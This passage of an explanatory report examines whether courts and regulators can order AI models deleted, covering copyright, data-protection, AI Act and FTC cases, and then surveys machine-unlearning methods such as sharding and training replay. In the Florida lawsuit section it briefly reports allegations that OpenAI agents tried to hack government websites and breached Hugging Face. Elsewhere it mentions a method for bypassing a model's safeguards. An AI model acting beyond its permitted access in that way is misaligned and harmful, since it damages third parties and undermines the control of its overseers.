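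A plaintiff who overcomes that obstacle still has to persuade the judge, because under section 503(b) a court "may" order destruction but doesn't have to. Courts apply the test from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), in which the Supreme Court held that a patent owner who proves infringement isn't automatically entitled to an injunction. The plaintiff must show that it has suffered an irreparable injury and that money would not make up for it. The judge then compares the hardship to each side and asks whether an injunction would harm the public. A publisher that sells licences to AI companies will have trouble showing that money would not make up for its injury. The owner of a model with hundreds of millions of users can argue strongly that destroying it would cause the owner serious hardship and harm the public.

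### Two courts on whether a model is a copy

Two European courts considered the first of these arguments within a week of each other in November 2025, and came to opposite results.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain. Its remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy", the model, into the country. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy even if it stored no photographs, because its makers had copied photographs to train it. The High Court disagreed. It accepted that an infringing copy might be intangible, such as a set of weights, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stable Diffusion's weights never had. Getty received permission to appeal on that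 point in December 2025.

The German music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The regional court held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's weights, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the weights store them as probabilities. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them, did not cover memorised lyrics. GEMA won an injunction and damages, but the court did not order OpenAI to destroy a model. The judgment was open to appeal when the court gave it.

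The two results conflict less than they seem to. GEMA could show that the model reproduced the lyrics almost word for word, while Getty's argument did not depend on showing that the model contained any particular photograph. If higher courts keep to that distinction, they will have to decide whether a model is a copy separately for each work. They may find that a model is a copy of a famous song but of almost nothing else, which would be an odd basis for destroying the whole model.

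### The Anthropic book settlement

The largest American copyright settlement over AI did not require any models to be deleted. Authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and so needed no permission, but that acquiring and keeping the pirated copies was infringement. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

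The NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a student publication in India, criticises this remedy for targeting stored datasets but not what the models had already learned. That description is fair, but the outcome follows from the ruling. Alsup had found infringement in the pirated library, not in the training, so the plaintiffs had little basis for demanding that the models be deleted. A court that found the training itself unlawful would have to consider whether to order the models deleted, a question this settlement avoided.

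### Europe's data-protection regulators

South Korea's order against Alipay shows that a data-protection regulator can make a company destroy a model without its consent. European regulators have similar corrective powers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each national authority can fine a company, ban it from processing personal data and order it to erase such data.

The GDPR does not mention models, but in December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities sit, explained how these powers apply to models. Its Opinion 28/2024 lists measures an authority might take when a company has developed a model with unlawfully processed data, including a fine, a temporary restriction and the erasure of the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part is not possible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset or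 the model itself, provided that this is proportionate. The board therefore treats deleting a model as a last resort, whereas the FTC made it a standard term of its settlements.

The opinion also limits this power. The GDPR applies only to personal data, and in the board's view a model trained on such data does not necessarily still contain it. A model counts as anonymous if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, by examining the weights or by asking it questions, is insignificant. The GDPR does not apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the training broke the law. A chatbot that recites people's addresses would not count as anonymous, but our two-weight scoring formula would, since nobody could recover an applicant's data from two numbers.

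In August 2024 Ireland's regulator took the social network X to court for training its Grok model on European users' posts. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected over about three months that year and later made the promise permanent, so the case ended without an order to delete the model. The regulator then asked the board for the opinion. The opinion guides the national authorities but does not bind judges, so a company ordered to delete a model could still argue in court that the GDPR allows the erasure of data but not of models.

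### Withdrawal and recall under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds powers that depend on a system's risks or on a breach of the Act, not on where the data came from. Two of these powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

Article 79 covers AI systems, such as a complete hiring product. If a national market-surveillance authority has reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it investigates. If it finds that the system breaks the Act, it must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most fifteen working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can itself ban or recall the product. These powers depend on which of the Act's duties are already in force. The EU is phasing the duties in, and some of those for high-risk systems are among the last to apply.

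Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, such as one behind a chatbot, to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that could affect the whole EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Neither article gives the power to order deletion. Under the Act, withdrawal keeps a system from reaching the market, and recall means getting it back from the businesses that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The provider could do all of this and still keep the weights. These measures are often enough for a dangerous product, because the provider can fix the model and return it to the market. But they don't stop a company that should never have had the training data from continuing to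 learn from the model in private.

### Stopping powers in the United States

Congress has given no agency comparable powers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI systems, and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose. A bill introduced in July 2026 is titled the AI Kill Switch Act, but a kill switch ordinarily halts a system without deleting its weights.

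The US government has stopped the use of models without such a law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government cited a method of getting around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known. The company then trained a filter to block it, and the models were back in use by 1 July. If the government had ordered the weights destroyed, Anthropic could not have restored the models even if it had won the argument.

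Perez also surveyed forty laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specified what the operator must preserve or when it may restart the system.

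## Can a model be deleted for what it does, even if its data were lawful?

In principle, a model can be deleted for what it does, but no regulator or court is known to have ordered this. The FTC came closest in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, but its order tied deletion to the shoppers' photos rather than to the model that made the mistakes. Private plaintiffs have asked for more. Their main difficulty is explaining why changing or stopping the product would not be enough, since the harm usually depends on the product built around a model as well as on its weights.

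### Two reasons to destroy a model

Christina Lee distinguishes between data-based deletion, which applies the principle behind disgorgement that nobody should profit from a wrong, and use-based deletion, which applies a principle of consumer protection. Use-based deletion aims to keep "something that is likely to cause harms to a lot of people" off the market, whether or not anyone did wrong (Lee, quoted by Kaminski in Jotwell).

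A regulator seeking a data-based deletion must prove that our employer obtained the job applications unlawfully and trained the hiring model on them. It must prove that the model's rankings caused harm, such as an unfair penalty for gaps in employment, only if it seeks a use-based deletion, and then it doesn't have to prove any fault in how the employer built the model.

After a data-based deletion, the employer may train a new model on lawful data, even if the new model ranks people exactly as the old one did. Such a replacement would defeat the purpose of a use-based deletion, but the employer would still lawfully hold the old applications and could retrain on them. A use-based order therefore has to restrict what the next model does, and that restriction may protect applicants more than the deletion does.

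In the United States, the FTC's most likely legal ground for a case over how a model is used is its power over unfair practices. The agency must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The FTC relied on this test in its case against Rite Aid.

### Rite Aid's face-matching system

The FTC says Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. Two outside vendors supplied the technology. According to the agency's complaint (FTC, 2023), Rite Aid built a database of at least tens of thousands of people, using pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and occasionally news reports. Cameras captured the faces of people entering the store, and the software compared them with the database.

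Each comparison produced a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the system sent an alert to employees' phones with both pictures and an instruction. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the score, so employees could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

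The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it and did not ask the first vendor about any tests. That vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Employees enrolled blurry and badly lit pictures, against company rules, and received little or no training on false matches.

A picture that a store in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020 had set off more than 1,000 alerts by July, over 99 per cent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded the outcome of fewer than 3 per cent of these alerts, and marked all of those a "Bad Match". Elsewhere, employees searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. They also called the police about a Black woman whom the system had matched with a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

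The FTC said these errors were especially likely to harm Black, Asian, Latino and female customers. Part of the reason was where Rite Aid installed the cameras. About 80 per cent of its stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 per cent of the stores with face recognition were in other areas.

The matching itself also seems to have been less reliable for some groups. Alerts with low confidence scores were more often wrong. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and when the enrolled person had a typically feminine name.

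This evidence is indirect. Over one period of about eight months, employees recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, so nobody could calculate an error rate for each group. But the evidence fits with earlier research. *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, from the privacy campaign group EPIC, cites a 2019 government study of most of the industry's models, which found the highest false-match rates for Black women.

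### What the Rite Aid order deleted

Rite Aid settled with the FTC in December 2023 without admitting or denying the allegations, and a judge signed the order on 23 February 2024. The order bans the company from using face recognition in its stores or online for five years. The ban made little practical difference, because Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020 and it closed its last stores in October 2025.

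The deletion clause gave Rite Aid 45 days to destroy the consumer photos and videos it had used or collected in running the system, along with "any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part therefrom". Within 60 days, the company also had to identify any third parties, other than government bodies, that had received this material. It then had to tell them to delete it and anything they had derived from it.

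This clearly covered the database of suspects, but it may not have covered the vendors' models. Running a shopper's face through a model does not change its weights, so a vendor's model would be "derived" from the shoppers' photos only if the vendor had trained it on them. The FTC's account of the system does not describe such training. If there was none, a vendor could erase Rite Aid's pictures and keep selling the same model to other shops.

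In an interview on the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss the case as broadening the remedy because the alleged wrong was the unfair use of a system, not the unlawful collection of data. That accurately describes why the FTC acted, but the deletion clause still identifies models by the data used to build them, as the Everalbum order did.

The order dealt with the errors themselves through conditions on use, all of which a company could meet without destroying any weights. Once the ban ended, Rite Aid could run a face-recognition system only if it tested the system at least once a year and measured whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability. Every month, it would have to remove pictures that had caused two or more false results. It would also have to switch off a system if the company lacked sound scientific evidence that the results were likely to be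 accurate, or if changes did not promptly remove a serious risk to consumers.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to fictional characters. That October, she sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida.

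Garcia asked for deletion on both data-based and use-based grounds. She claimed that the company had taken her son's most intimate personal information and used his conversations to train its models. She also claimed that the chatbot was dangerous when used in a foreseeable way and had been a substantial factor in his death.

The two claims would apply to different models. The first would cover any model the company had trained on the boy's conversations, however safe, but not an equally dangerous model trained without them. The second would cover the model he had talked to, even if it had not been trained on his conversations.

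In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's product-liability claims, but only so far as those claims concerned defects in the app rather than its ideas or expressions. The company could correct one such defect, the failure to check users' ages, without changing the model's weights, so a ruling for Garcia on that point would not by itself have justified deleting the model.

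The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. The court never decided whether it could order the model destroyed, and there is no public sign that the settlement required that. Character.AI had already barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, which addressed the danger to teenagers and left the model available to adults.

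### Suits to stop development

Two lawsuits in 2026 have asked courts to stop companies from building new models because of the danger those models pose. An order to halt development would not delete a company's existing models, and the company could keep selling access to them unless the order also forbade that.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. On 28 September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court for a temporary injunction. *Florida asks a court to stop OpenAI building new AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would bar the company from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. It would also stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without parental consent and from misrepresenting how safe and accurate ChatGPT is.

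The requests about children's data and false claims are familiar from consumer-protection cases, but the request to halt development goes much further. To support it, the state cites incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including attempts to hack US government websites and a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state also cites the company's support for limits, saying that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Downing (2026) reports in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* that OpenAI said it had already paused training its most capable models the week before.

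The remedy does not match that evidence very well, because existing models caused the incidents and a halt to new ones would leave those models in place.

On 12 November, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed the second suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal, in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), reports that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

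Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice, which may help the nonprofits. No ruling on their suit or on Florida's motion was known as of early December 2026.

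### What would count as a defect in a model?

Both suits rely partly on fears about future models, but use-based deletion requires a fault in a model that already exists. Product recall law offers a way to define such a fault. According to Kaminski, Lee finds that a recall requires "a pattern of hazardous defect" in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, but no proof of wrongdoing.

When wheels on some General Motors pickups failed, the company blamed owners for overloading the trucks. In *United States v. General Motors* (1975), a US federal appeals court held that a part is defective if a significant number fail in normal operation, including failures from abuse the maker could have foreseen. Judges should consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how important the part is to safety.

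Much of this also applies to AI. A developer could not excuse a chatbot's harmful answers by blaming users for misuse it should have expected. Nor would a regulator have to identify which weights caused the answers, which is difficult in a neural network. Carmakers similarly widened their recalls of Takata airbags in 2014 before anyone had established why the airbags were rupturing.

But a wheel has one job, so it is easy to tell when it fails. The hiring model also has one job, which is to rank applicants for warehouse work. Its penalty for employment gaps would be a defect if a model that ignored gaps predicted applicants' performance just as well. A general-purpose model has no single job against which to measure failure. Its ability to stay in character makes it good at fiction but can also make it dangerous for a distressed teenager, and reducing that danger may make it worse at fiction.

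Comparing a model with its rivals is probably the best way to judge whether its danger is avoidable. If the rivals are about as useful but encourage self-harm far less often, the developer will struggle to argue that a useful model has to be this dangerous. If they all fail at a similar rate, the case against any one of them is weaker, though the whole group may still need regulation. The FTC's unfairness test is a further obstacle to deletion, because the benefits of a model with hundreds of millions of users could outweigh even serious injuries to a few.

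### Proving a pattern of harm

A chatbot that holds 500 million conversations a week and says something dangerous in one out of every million would fail about 500 times a week, but someone who tested it with 10,000 conversations would probably see no failures. The *General Motors* court did not require a large percentage of parts to fail, so a rate this low could still count if the consequences were grave.

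The company usually holds the records that would reveal such a pattern, if it has kept them. In Rite Aid's case, the FTC had to infer many errors from the times and places of alerts. It found more than 2,000 alerts that came so soon after a distant alert for the same person that one individual could hardly have caused both.

A regulator could test the hiring model by submitting 1,000 applications twice, once with a two-year employment gap and once without, keeping everything else the same. If the gap pushed 300 applicants below the cut-off and lifted nobody above it, the regulator would have shown that the model penalizes employment gaps, and would not have needed to examine its weights.

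Chatbots are harder to test. They can answer the same message differently each time, and the harm may come only after months of conversation. It is also hard to show that the chatbot caused the harm, since people already in distress may be more likely to confide in one. Meanwhile, the company may have replaced the model, leaving a regulator to test a different one from the model that did the damage.

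### The same weights in different products

Even a well-documented pattern of harm may not show that the model's weights are at fault. Suppose a face-recognition model mistakes one person for another once in every million comparisons. If a phone uses the model to check a face against its owner's, a stranger who picks up the phone has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking it.

Now a shop uses the same model to compare each customer with N pictures of suspected thieves. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that an innocent customer sets off at least one false alert is

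1 − (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ

With 20,000 pictures, about one in 50 innocent customers would trigger a false alert. With 200 pictures, that falls to one in 5,000. The shop could also raise the threshold for an alert, though it would then miss more real matches, or make employees check someone's identity before asking them to leave.

Some faults do appear in every product that uses the weights. If the model makes ten times as many false matches for Black women, their chance of a false alert in the shop with 20,000 pictures is about 18 per cent. On the phone it is still only one in 100,000. Whether the bias does serious harm therefore depends on the use. A regulator that destroyed the weights because of the harm in the shop would also remove them from the phone.

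### Is the wider remedy worth having?

Hutson and Winters support use-based deletion. In the 2024 version of their article, they write that a model that discriminates could be a target for destruction however its developer trained it. Their main argument is deterrence, which they had also argued in 2022 about models built by illegal means. They accept that deletion is blunt but think it has to hurt, because a company that could lose its whole product will take more care from the start. They also argue that deletion would help enforcers, who have far less information and power than the technology companies they police.

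The threat of deletion deters only if it falls on whoever can prevent the harm. A company that takes data unlawfully and trains a model on them loses its own model, but harm from a model's use often involves several companies. Lee objects, in Kaminski's summary, that deletion may barely affect the actual wrongdoer while burdening others who use the same model for different purposes. Rite Aid enrolled the bad pictures, failed to train its employees and told them to confront people. If a vendor's model had been destroyed, Rite Aid could have replaced the vendor, as it had already done once.

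The vendors still bear some blame. At least one sold a system for identifying suspected criminals while refusing to vouch for its accuracy. The threat of deletion might have made that vendor test its model before selling it, although liability for false matches could have had the same effect without deleting the model.

Lee accepts use-based deletion where the offence is egregious or the potential harm great, but expects that "in many instances, this will not be the case". Her exception fits best where a model has hardly any legitimate use. Suppose a developer lawfully obtains pictures of adults and uses them to train a model whose only purpose is to turn ordinary photos of real people into fake nudes. No warning or change to the app would make that product acceptable. Under a ban on use, the developer would still have the weights and could sell them, or someone could steal them. Deleting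 every copy would remove that risk with little loss to anyone else.

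## Can data be taken back out of a trained model?

A company can remove data from a model by retraining it without that data, which is simple but can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for the largest models. Cheaper methods can give the same result, or come provably close to it, but they mainly suit small models and companies that prepared before training. Researchers have no cheap method that reliably matches retraining for a large neural network trained in the ordinary way.

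### What counts as removal

The examples whose influence a company must remove from a model are called the forget set. If an employer trained its model on 200,000 job applications, the forget set might be 50 of them. The goal is to get the model the employer would have had if it had trained on only the other 199,950.

Training without the deleted data would not produce one particular model. Training programs usually start from random weights and shuffle the records, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines the goal in terms of probability. Unlearning is exact if training on the full dataset and then removing some records yields each possible model with the same probability as training without those records. The weights alone cannot show whether a company removed the data, because different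 datasets can lead to the same weights. Exactness depends on the procedure the company followed, and proving that it followed a given procedure is a separate problem.

Approximate unlearning means adjusting a trained model so that it resembles one that was never trained on the data to be removed. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, defines the task as making the model's outputs as close as possible to those of a model retrained without that data.

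Approximate methods can leave evidence of the deleted data in the model. Suppose the hiring formula's weight for diving certificates starts at zero, and only one applicant had such a certificate. Without that application, the weight would have stayed at zero. If an approximate method shrinks it to 0.001, the scores barely change, but anyone who reads the weights can still tell that someone with a diving certificate applied.

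Even exact unlearning may leave the model behaving much as before. If the employer removes 50 applications from people with employment gaps, the model will still have learned to penalise gaps from thousands of others. Removing the influence of specific data is a different task from removing a behaviour that isn't tied to identified data.

### What retraining costs

Retraining automatically meets the definition of exact unlearning. The company runs its usual training program on the remaining data and doesn't need to know how the removed data affected the old weights.

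Retraining a small model without the removed data takes little time. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to tell handwritten threes from eights in 15.6 seconds. Training a small neural network to read house numbers took them about an hour and a half. The employer in our example could retrain its two-weight formula whenever an applicant asked to have their data removed.

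The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts estimates up to July 2026 from the research group Epoch AI. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016.

Repeating a training run is still much cheaper than developing a model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, including only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic data and basic research, which a company would not have to repeat just to leave out some data.

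The largest developers could afford to retrain a model once, but no company could afford to do it each time somebody asked for their data to be removed. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a $500 million training run would be about 5 per cent of that amount.

Retraining also changes parts of the model's behaviour that nobody wanted to change. In *AI Model Disgorgement*, Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2023) argue that this would make most large systems "essentially unusable", because other software depends on the old model's behaviour. That seems too strong, since developers regularly replace their models and customers adapt, but an unplanned replacement could still be disruptive.

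### What a company has to arrange before training

Achille and colleagues, who worked at Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorted the available methods by when a company must act. Their list predates some of the methods below, but it shows how many options a company loses once it has trained its model.

| Method | When the company must act | Effect on the data's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the remaining data | After the request | Removes it completely |
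| Selective unlearning, which adjusts the finished model | After the request | Reduces it, with at best a statistical guarantee |
| Compartmentalisation, which trains separate models on separate parts of the data | Before training | Removes it completely once the company drops or retrains the affected models |
| Differential privacy, which adds noise during training | Before training | Keeps it small from the start, for any one record |
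| Dataset emulation, which trains on synthetic substitutes | Before training | Keeps the originals out of the final model's training data |

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the number ε (epsilon) sets the limit. If ε is 0.01, the probability can change by at most about 1 per cent, so the employer could reasonably say that it had nothing to remove when one applicant withdrew.

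The guarantee weakens quickly for groups, because the limits multiply. For 1,000 applicants, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. The noise also makes models less accurate. When Guo and colleagues trained a network to read house-number digits with ε at about 0.1, it got only 22.7 per cent right. Achille and colleagues say the accuracy loss may be greatest for under-represented groups, because the noise obscures patterns that appear in only a few records.

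In dataset emulation, a company trains one model on the original data, uses it to generate synthetic data, and trains the final model on the synthetic data. Achille and colleagues tried this with pictures of flowers, and the final model classified 52 per cent correctly, compared with 96 per cent for a model trained on the originals. Better synthetic data might close that gap. But the final model's abilities would still come from the original pictures, so an FTC order against anything developed "in whole or in part" with them could well cover it.

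### Training in separate shards

The best-known form of compartmentalisation is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. Bourtoule and colleagues designed it to reduce the computation needed for retraining by limiting how much of the model each record can influence.

Our employer would divide its 200,000 applications at random into 20 shards of 10,000 and train a separate model on each, with no information passing between models during training. When someone new applies, the system runs the application through all 20 models and takes a majority vote or averages their scores. If a past applicant then withdraws, the employer deletes that application from its shard and retrains that shard's model on the other 9,999. The remaining 19 models were not trained on the application, so they can stay as they are.

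Slicing saves a little more time. The employer divides each shard into, say, 50 slices of 200 applications. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a checkpoint, then on the first two slices and saves another, and so on. If the withdrawn application is in slice 30, the employer can restart from the checkpoint it saved after slice 29. On average, slicing makes retraining a shard at most 1.5 times faster, because the later stages use more data and take the longest.

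The savings depend on how many applications the employer must remove. Each has a one-in-20 chance of being in any given shard, so a shard escapes K random deletions with probability (1 − 1/20)ᴷ. The share of shards that the employer should expect to retrain is

1 − (1 − 1/20)ᴷ

Removing one application takes 5 per cent of the computation needed to retrain everything. Removing 20 together takes 64 per cent, and removing 60 together takes 95 per cent, even though 60 applications are only 0.03 per cent of the employer's data. Handling requests one at a time would take more computation, since each means retraining a shard, and 20 requests would take as much as one full retraining.

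More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data. With 1,000 shards, 60 deletions would affect only about 6 per cent of the shards, but each model would learn from just 200 applications. Bourtoule and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than five percentage points on simple tasks when they used more than 20 shards.

Splitting the training data into 20 shards of 50 slices each made removing eight records from a shopping dataset 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photos in 1,000 categories, removing 39 photos was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of photos for which the model's top five guesses included the right category fell by 19.45 percentage points.

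The accuracy loss shrinks if each shard's model starts from a base model that already recognises images. In a test with ten shards, the same measure fell by less than one point. But sharding then lets the company remove only the data it added itself, not any unlawful data in the base model.

The guarantee of exactness also assumes that people's decisions to withdraw their data don't depend on the model's output. In practice they might, for example if a chatbot recites someone's address. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that drawing the shards independently of one another, so that a record may be in several, makes guarantees possible in that case too.

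SISA therefore suits occasional requests from individuals. Bourtoule and colleagues cite evidence that people ask for the removal of about one record in a million, which for our employer would be less than one application. SISA is less suited to removing data that was unlawfully collected in bulk. If the employer had copied 20,000 of its applications from a job board and spread them at random across the shards, each shard would contain about 1,000 of them, and the employer would have to retrain all 20 models.

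A company that had put all the disputed data in one shard, however, could drop that shard's model immediately, without retraining anything. Achille and colleagues suggest this for data under a licence that will expire. It is less likely to help in an enforcement case, because a company that doubts a source enough to isolate it could have asked for permission. A model trained only on one job board's users may also be skewed, which would affect the combined scores. In Cambridge Analytica's case, the whole formula came from the disputed data, so sharding would not have left anything worth keeping.

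### Correcting the weights directly

For simple models, a company can calculate the result of retraining without doing it. Suppose an employer uses a formula with one weight, score = w × (years of experience), and trains it on three people with three, four and five years' experience. The recruiter didn't invite the first person, which is recorded as a 0, but invited the other two, which are each recorded as a 1. The weight with the smallest total squared error is 0.18.

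The applicant with five years' experience withdraws. The formula gives that person 0.9, which is 0.1 too low, so including the application had raised the weight. To undo this effect, the employer multiplies the 0.1 error by five years to get 0.5, then divides by 25, the sum of the squares of the other two applicants' years of experience (3² + 4²). The result is 0.02, so the employer lowers the weight from 0.18 to 0.16. Retraining on the other two applications would also give exactly 0.16.

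This calculation is called a Newton step. It is exact here because the squared error, plotted against the weight, is a parabola, and the pull and the stiffness are enough to locate its new lowest point. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, has an error curve that is also bowl-shaped but not a parabola. The step therefore lands slightly off the lowest point, and someone may be able to learn something about the removed record from the discrepancy.

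In a method they call certified removal, Guo and colleagues hide the discrepancy with random noise added during training. Every possible outcome must be nearly as likely after removal as it would be after training without the record. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, for a chosen ε, and setting ε to zero would require exact unlearning. Each removal adds to the discrepancy, and once the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the company has to retrain. The company must therefore prepare for removals before training, even though it makes each correction only after a request.

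One experiment used a classifier for photos of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. Preparing it for removals reduced its accuracy from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent, but it could then handle more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining. Unusual examples were harder to remove because they had affected the weights more. A job applicant with an unusual career may therefore be easier to recognise in a model and also harder to remove from it.

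The method is hard to apply to large neural networks because their error has many valleys instead of forming a single bowl. One record can influence which valley training ends up in. A small correction moves the model to the lowest point nearby, but training without the record might have led to a different valley. Guo and colleagues say their method does not support such models.

The calculation also becomes enormous, because with more than one weight the stiffness is a table with a row and a column for every weight. A model with a billion weights would need a table of 10^18 numbers. The scene classifier avoided both problems because Guo and colleagues trained only its last layer, on top of a network that others had trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The method could not remove any of those pictures from the underlying network.

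Later researchers have developed certified methods for neural networks too. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that these methods typically need more than the data to be removed, such as the rest of the training data.

Removing a large amount of data is difficult even for simple models. In *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) worked out how closely any method can approximate retraining using the old model, the data to be removed and only a sample of the remaining data. For models trained on squared error, the unavoidable inaccuracy grows with the share of data to be removed and with how much those data differ from the rest, so the worst case is a large unlawful collection from an unusual source.

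### Replaying the training run

A more recent proposal, *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah, 2025), makes exact removal possible for an ordinary neural network without dividing it into shards. The company records the training process so that it can repeat it without the data to be removed.

During the original run, the company logs which examples were in each small batch, their order, the batch's random seed, the step size, and when the program updated the weights. It also saves checkpoints, including the optimiser's state (running averages that the program uses to size each update), and records the exact software and hardware.

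To remove a record, the company returns to the last checkpoint before the program first used it and repeats the training from there. Wherever the removed record appears in the log, the program substitutes a blank that has no effect on the weights. The other records keep their places, seeds and step sizes.

Abdullah tested this on models with up to 2.8 billion weights, using one graphics processor for each run. After a replay without a random 5 per cent of the data, every weight in the largest model matched the result of a separate run of the same altered procedure. The log took up about 4 megabytes, compared with 11 gigabytes for a single checkpoint.

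The match is exact only when blanks replace the removed data in the training batches. Ordinary retraining would close up the gaps instead, and when Abdullah tried that on a smaller model, it produced different weights. This is not a serious objection, because the replay doesn't use the removed text and ordinary retraining has no single correct result.

The bigger drawback is that replay saves little work. If training uses each record once and the company must remove m records at random, the company should expect to repeat about m/(m + 1) of the run, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place. That is half the run for one record and 95 per cent for 20, compared with 64 per cent for 20 deletions under SISA with 20 shards. Replaying the 2.8-billion-weight model's training took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

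More work must be repeated when a program goes through the data several times. If the employer's program makes ten passes, it will have used every application by the end of the first, so the employer must always repeat at least nine-tenths of the work. Replay takes little computation only when the disputed data was first used late in training, for example in a final round of fine-tuning.

The method works only on models whose developers kept such a log. Abdullah also replayed only some further training of models that others had already trained. Developers train the largest models on thousands of processors at once, where tiny differences in the order of calculations can change the result. Abdullah has not shown that replay works across even two processors.

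### Why quick fixes cannot match retraining in general

A company that made none of these preparations might try to run training in reverse. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example. Gradient ascent, the simplest fast method for unlearning, adjusts them to increase the error on the examples in the forget set. Yu and colleagues at Princeton call a method "local" if it calculates its changes from the forget set alone, as gradient ascent does. Local methods take little compute because they don't revisit the rest of the data.

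The group showed that local methods cannot match retraining in general, because the outcome depends on the order in which the model learned things, and these methods don't account for that order. Developers usually train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. Two models that went through the same stages in a different order can give similar answers and still have different weights.

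Suppose two versions of a model with one weight differ by 0.01, and each step of gradient ascent widens the gap by 10 per cent. After 50 steps the gap is about 1.17. If retraining would give the same result for both, at most one can be close to that result. Yu and colleagues prove that, for linear models with more weights than they need to fit their data, the gap between two models' predictions eventually grows exponentially in this way.

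They have no such proof for language models, so they tested five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They trained each on four datasets, covering instruction following, facts about invented authors, school maths problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, and kept the other three datasets in the same order. They then used gradient ascent and two gentler variants to make the models unlearn the refusals, which served as a convenient test case.

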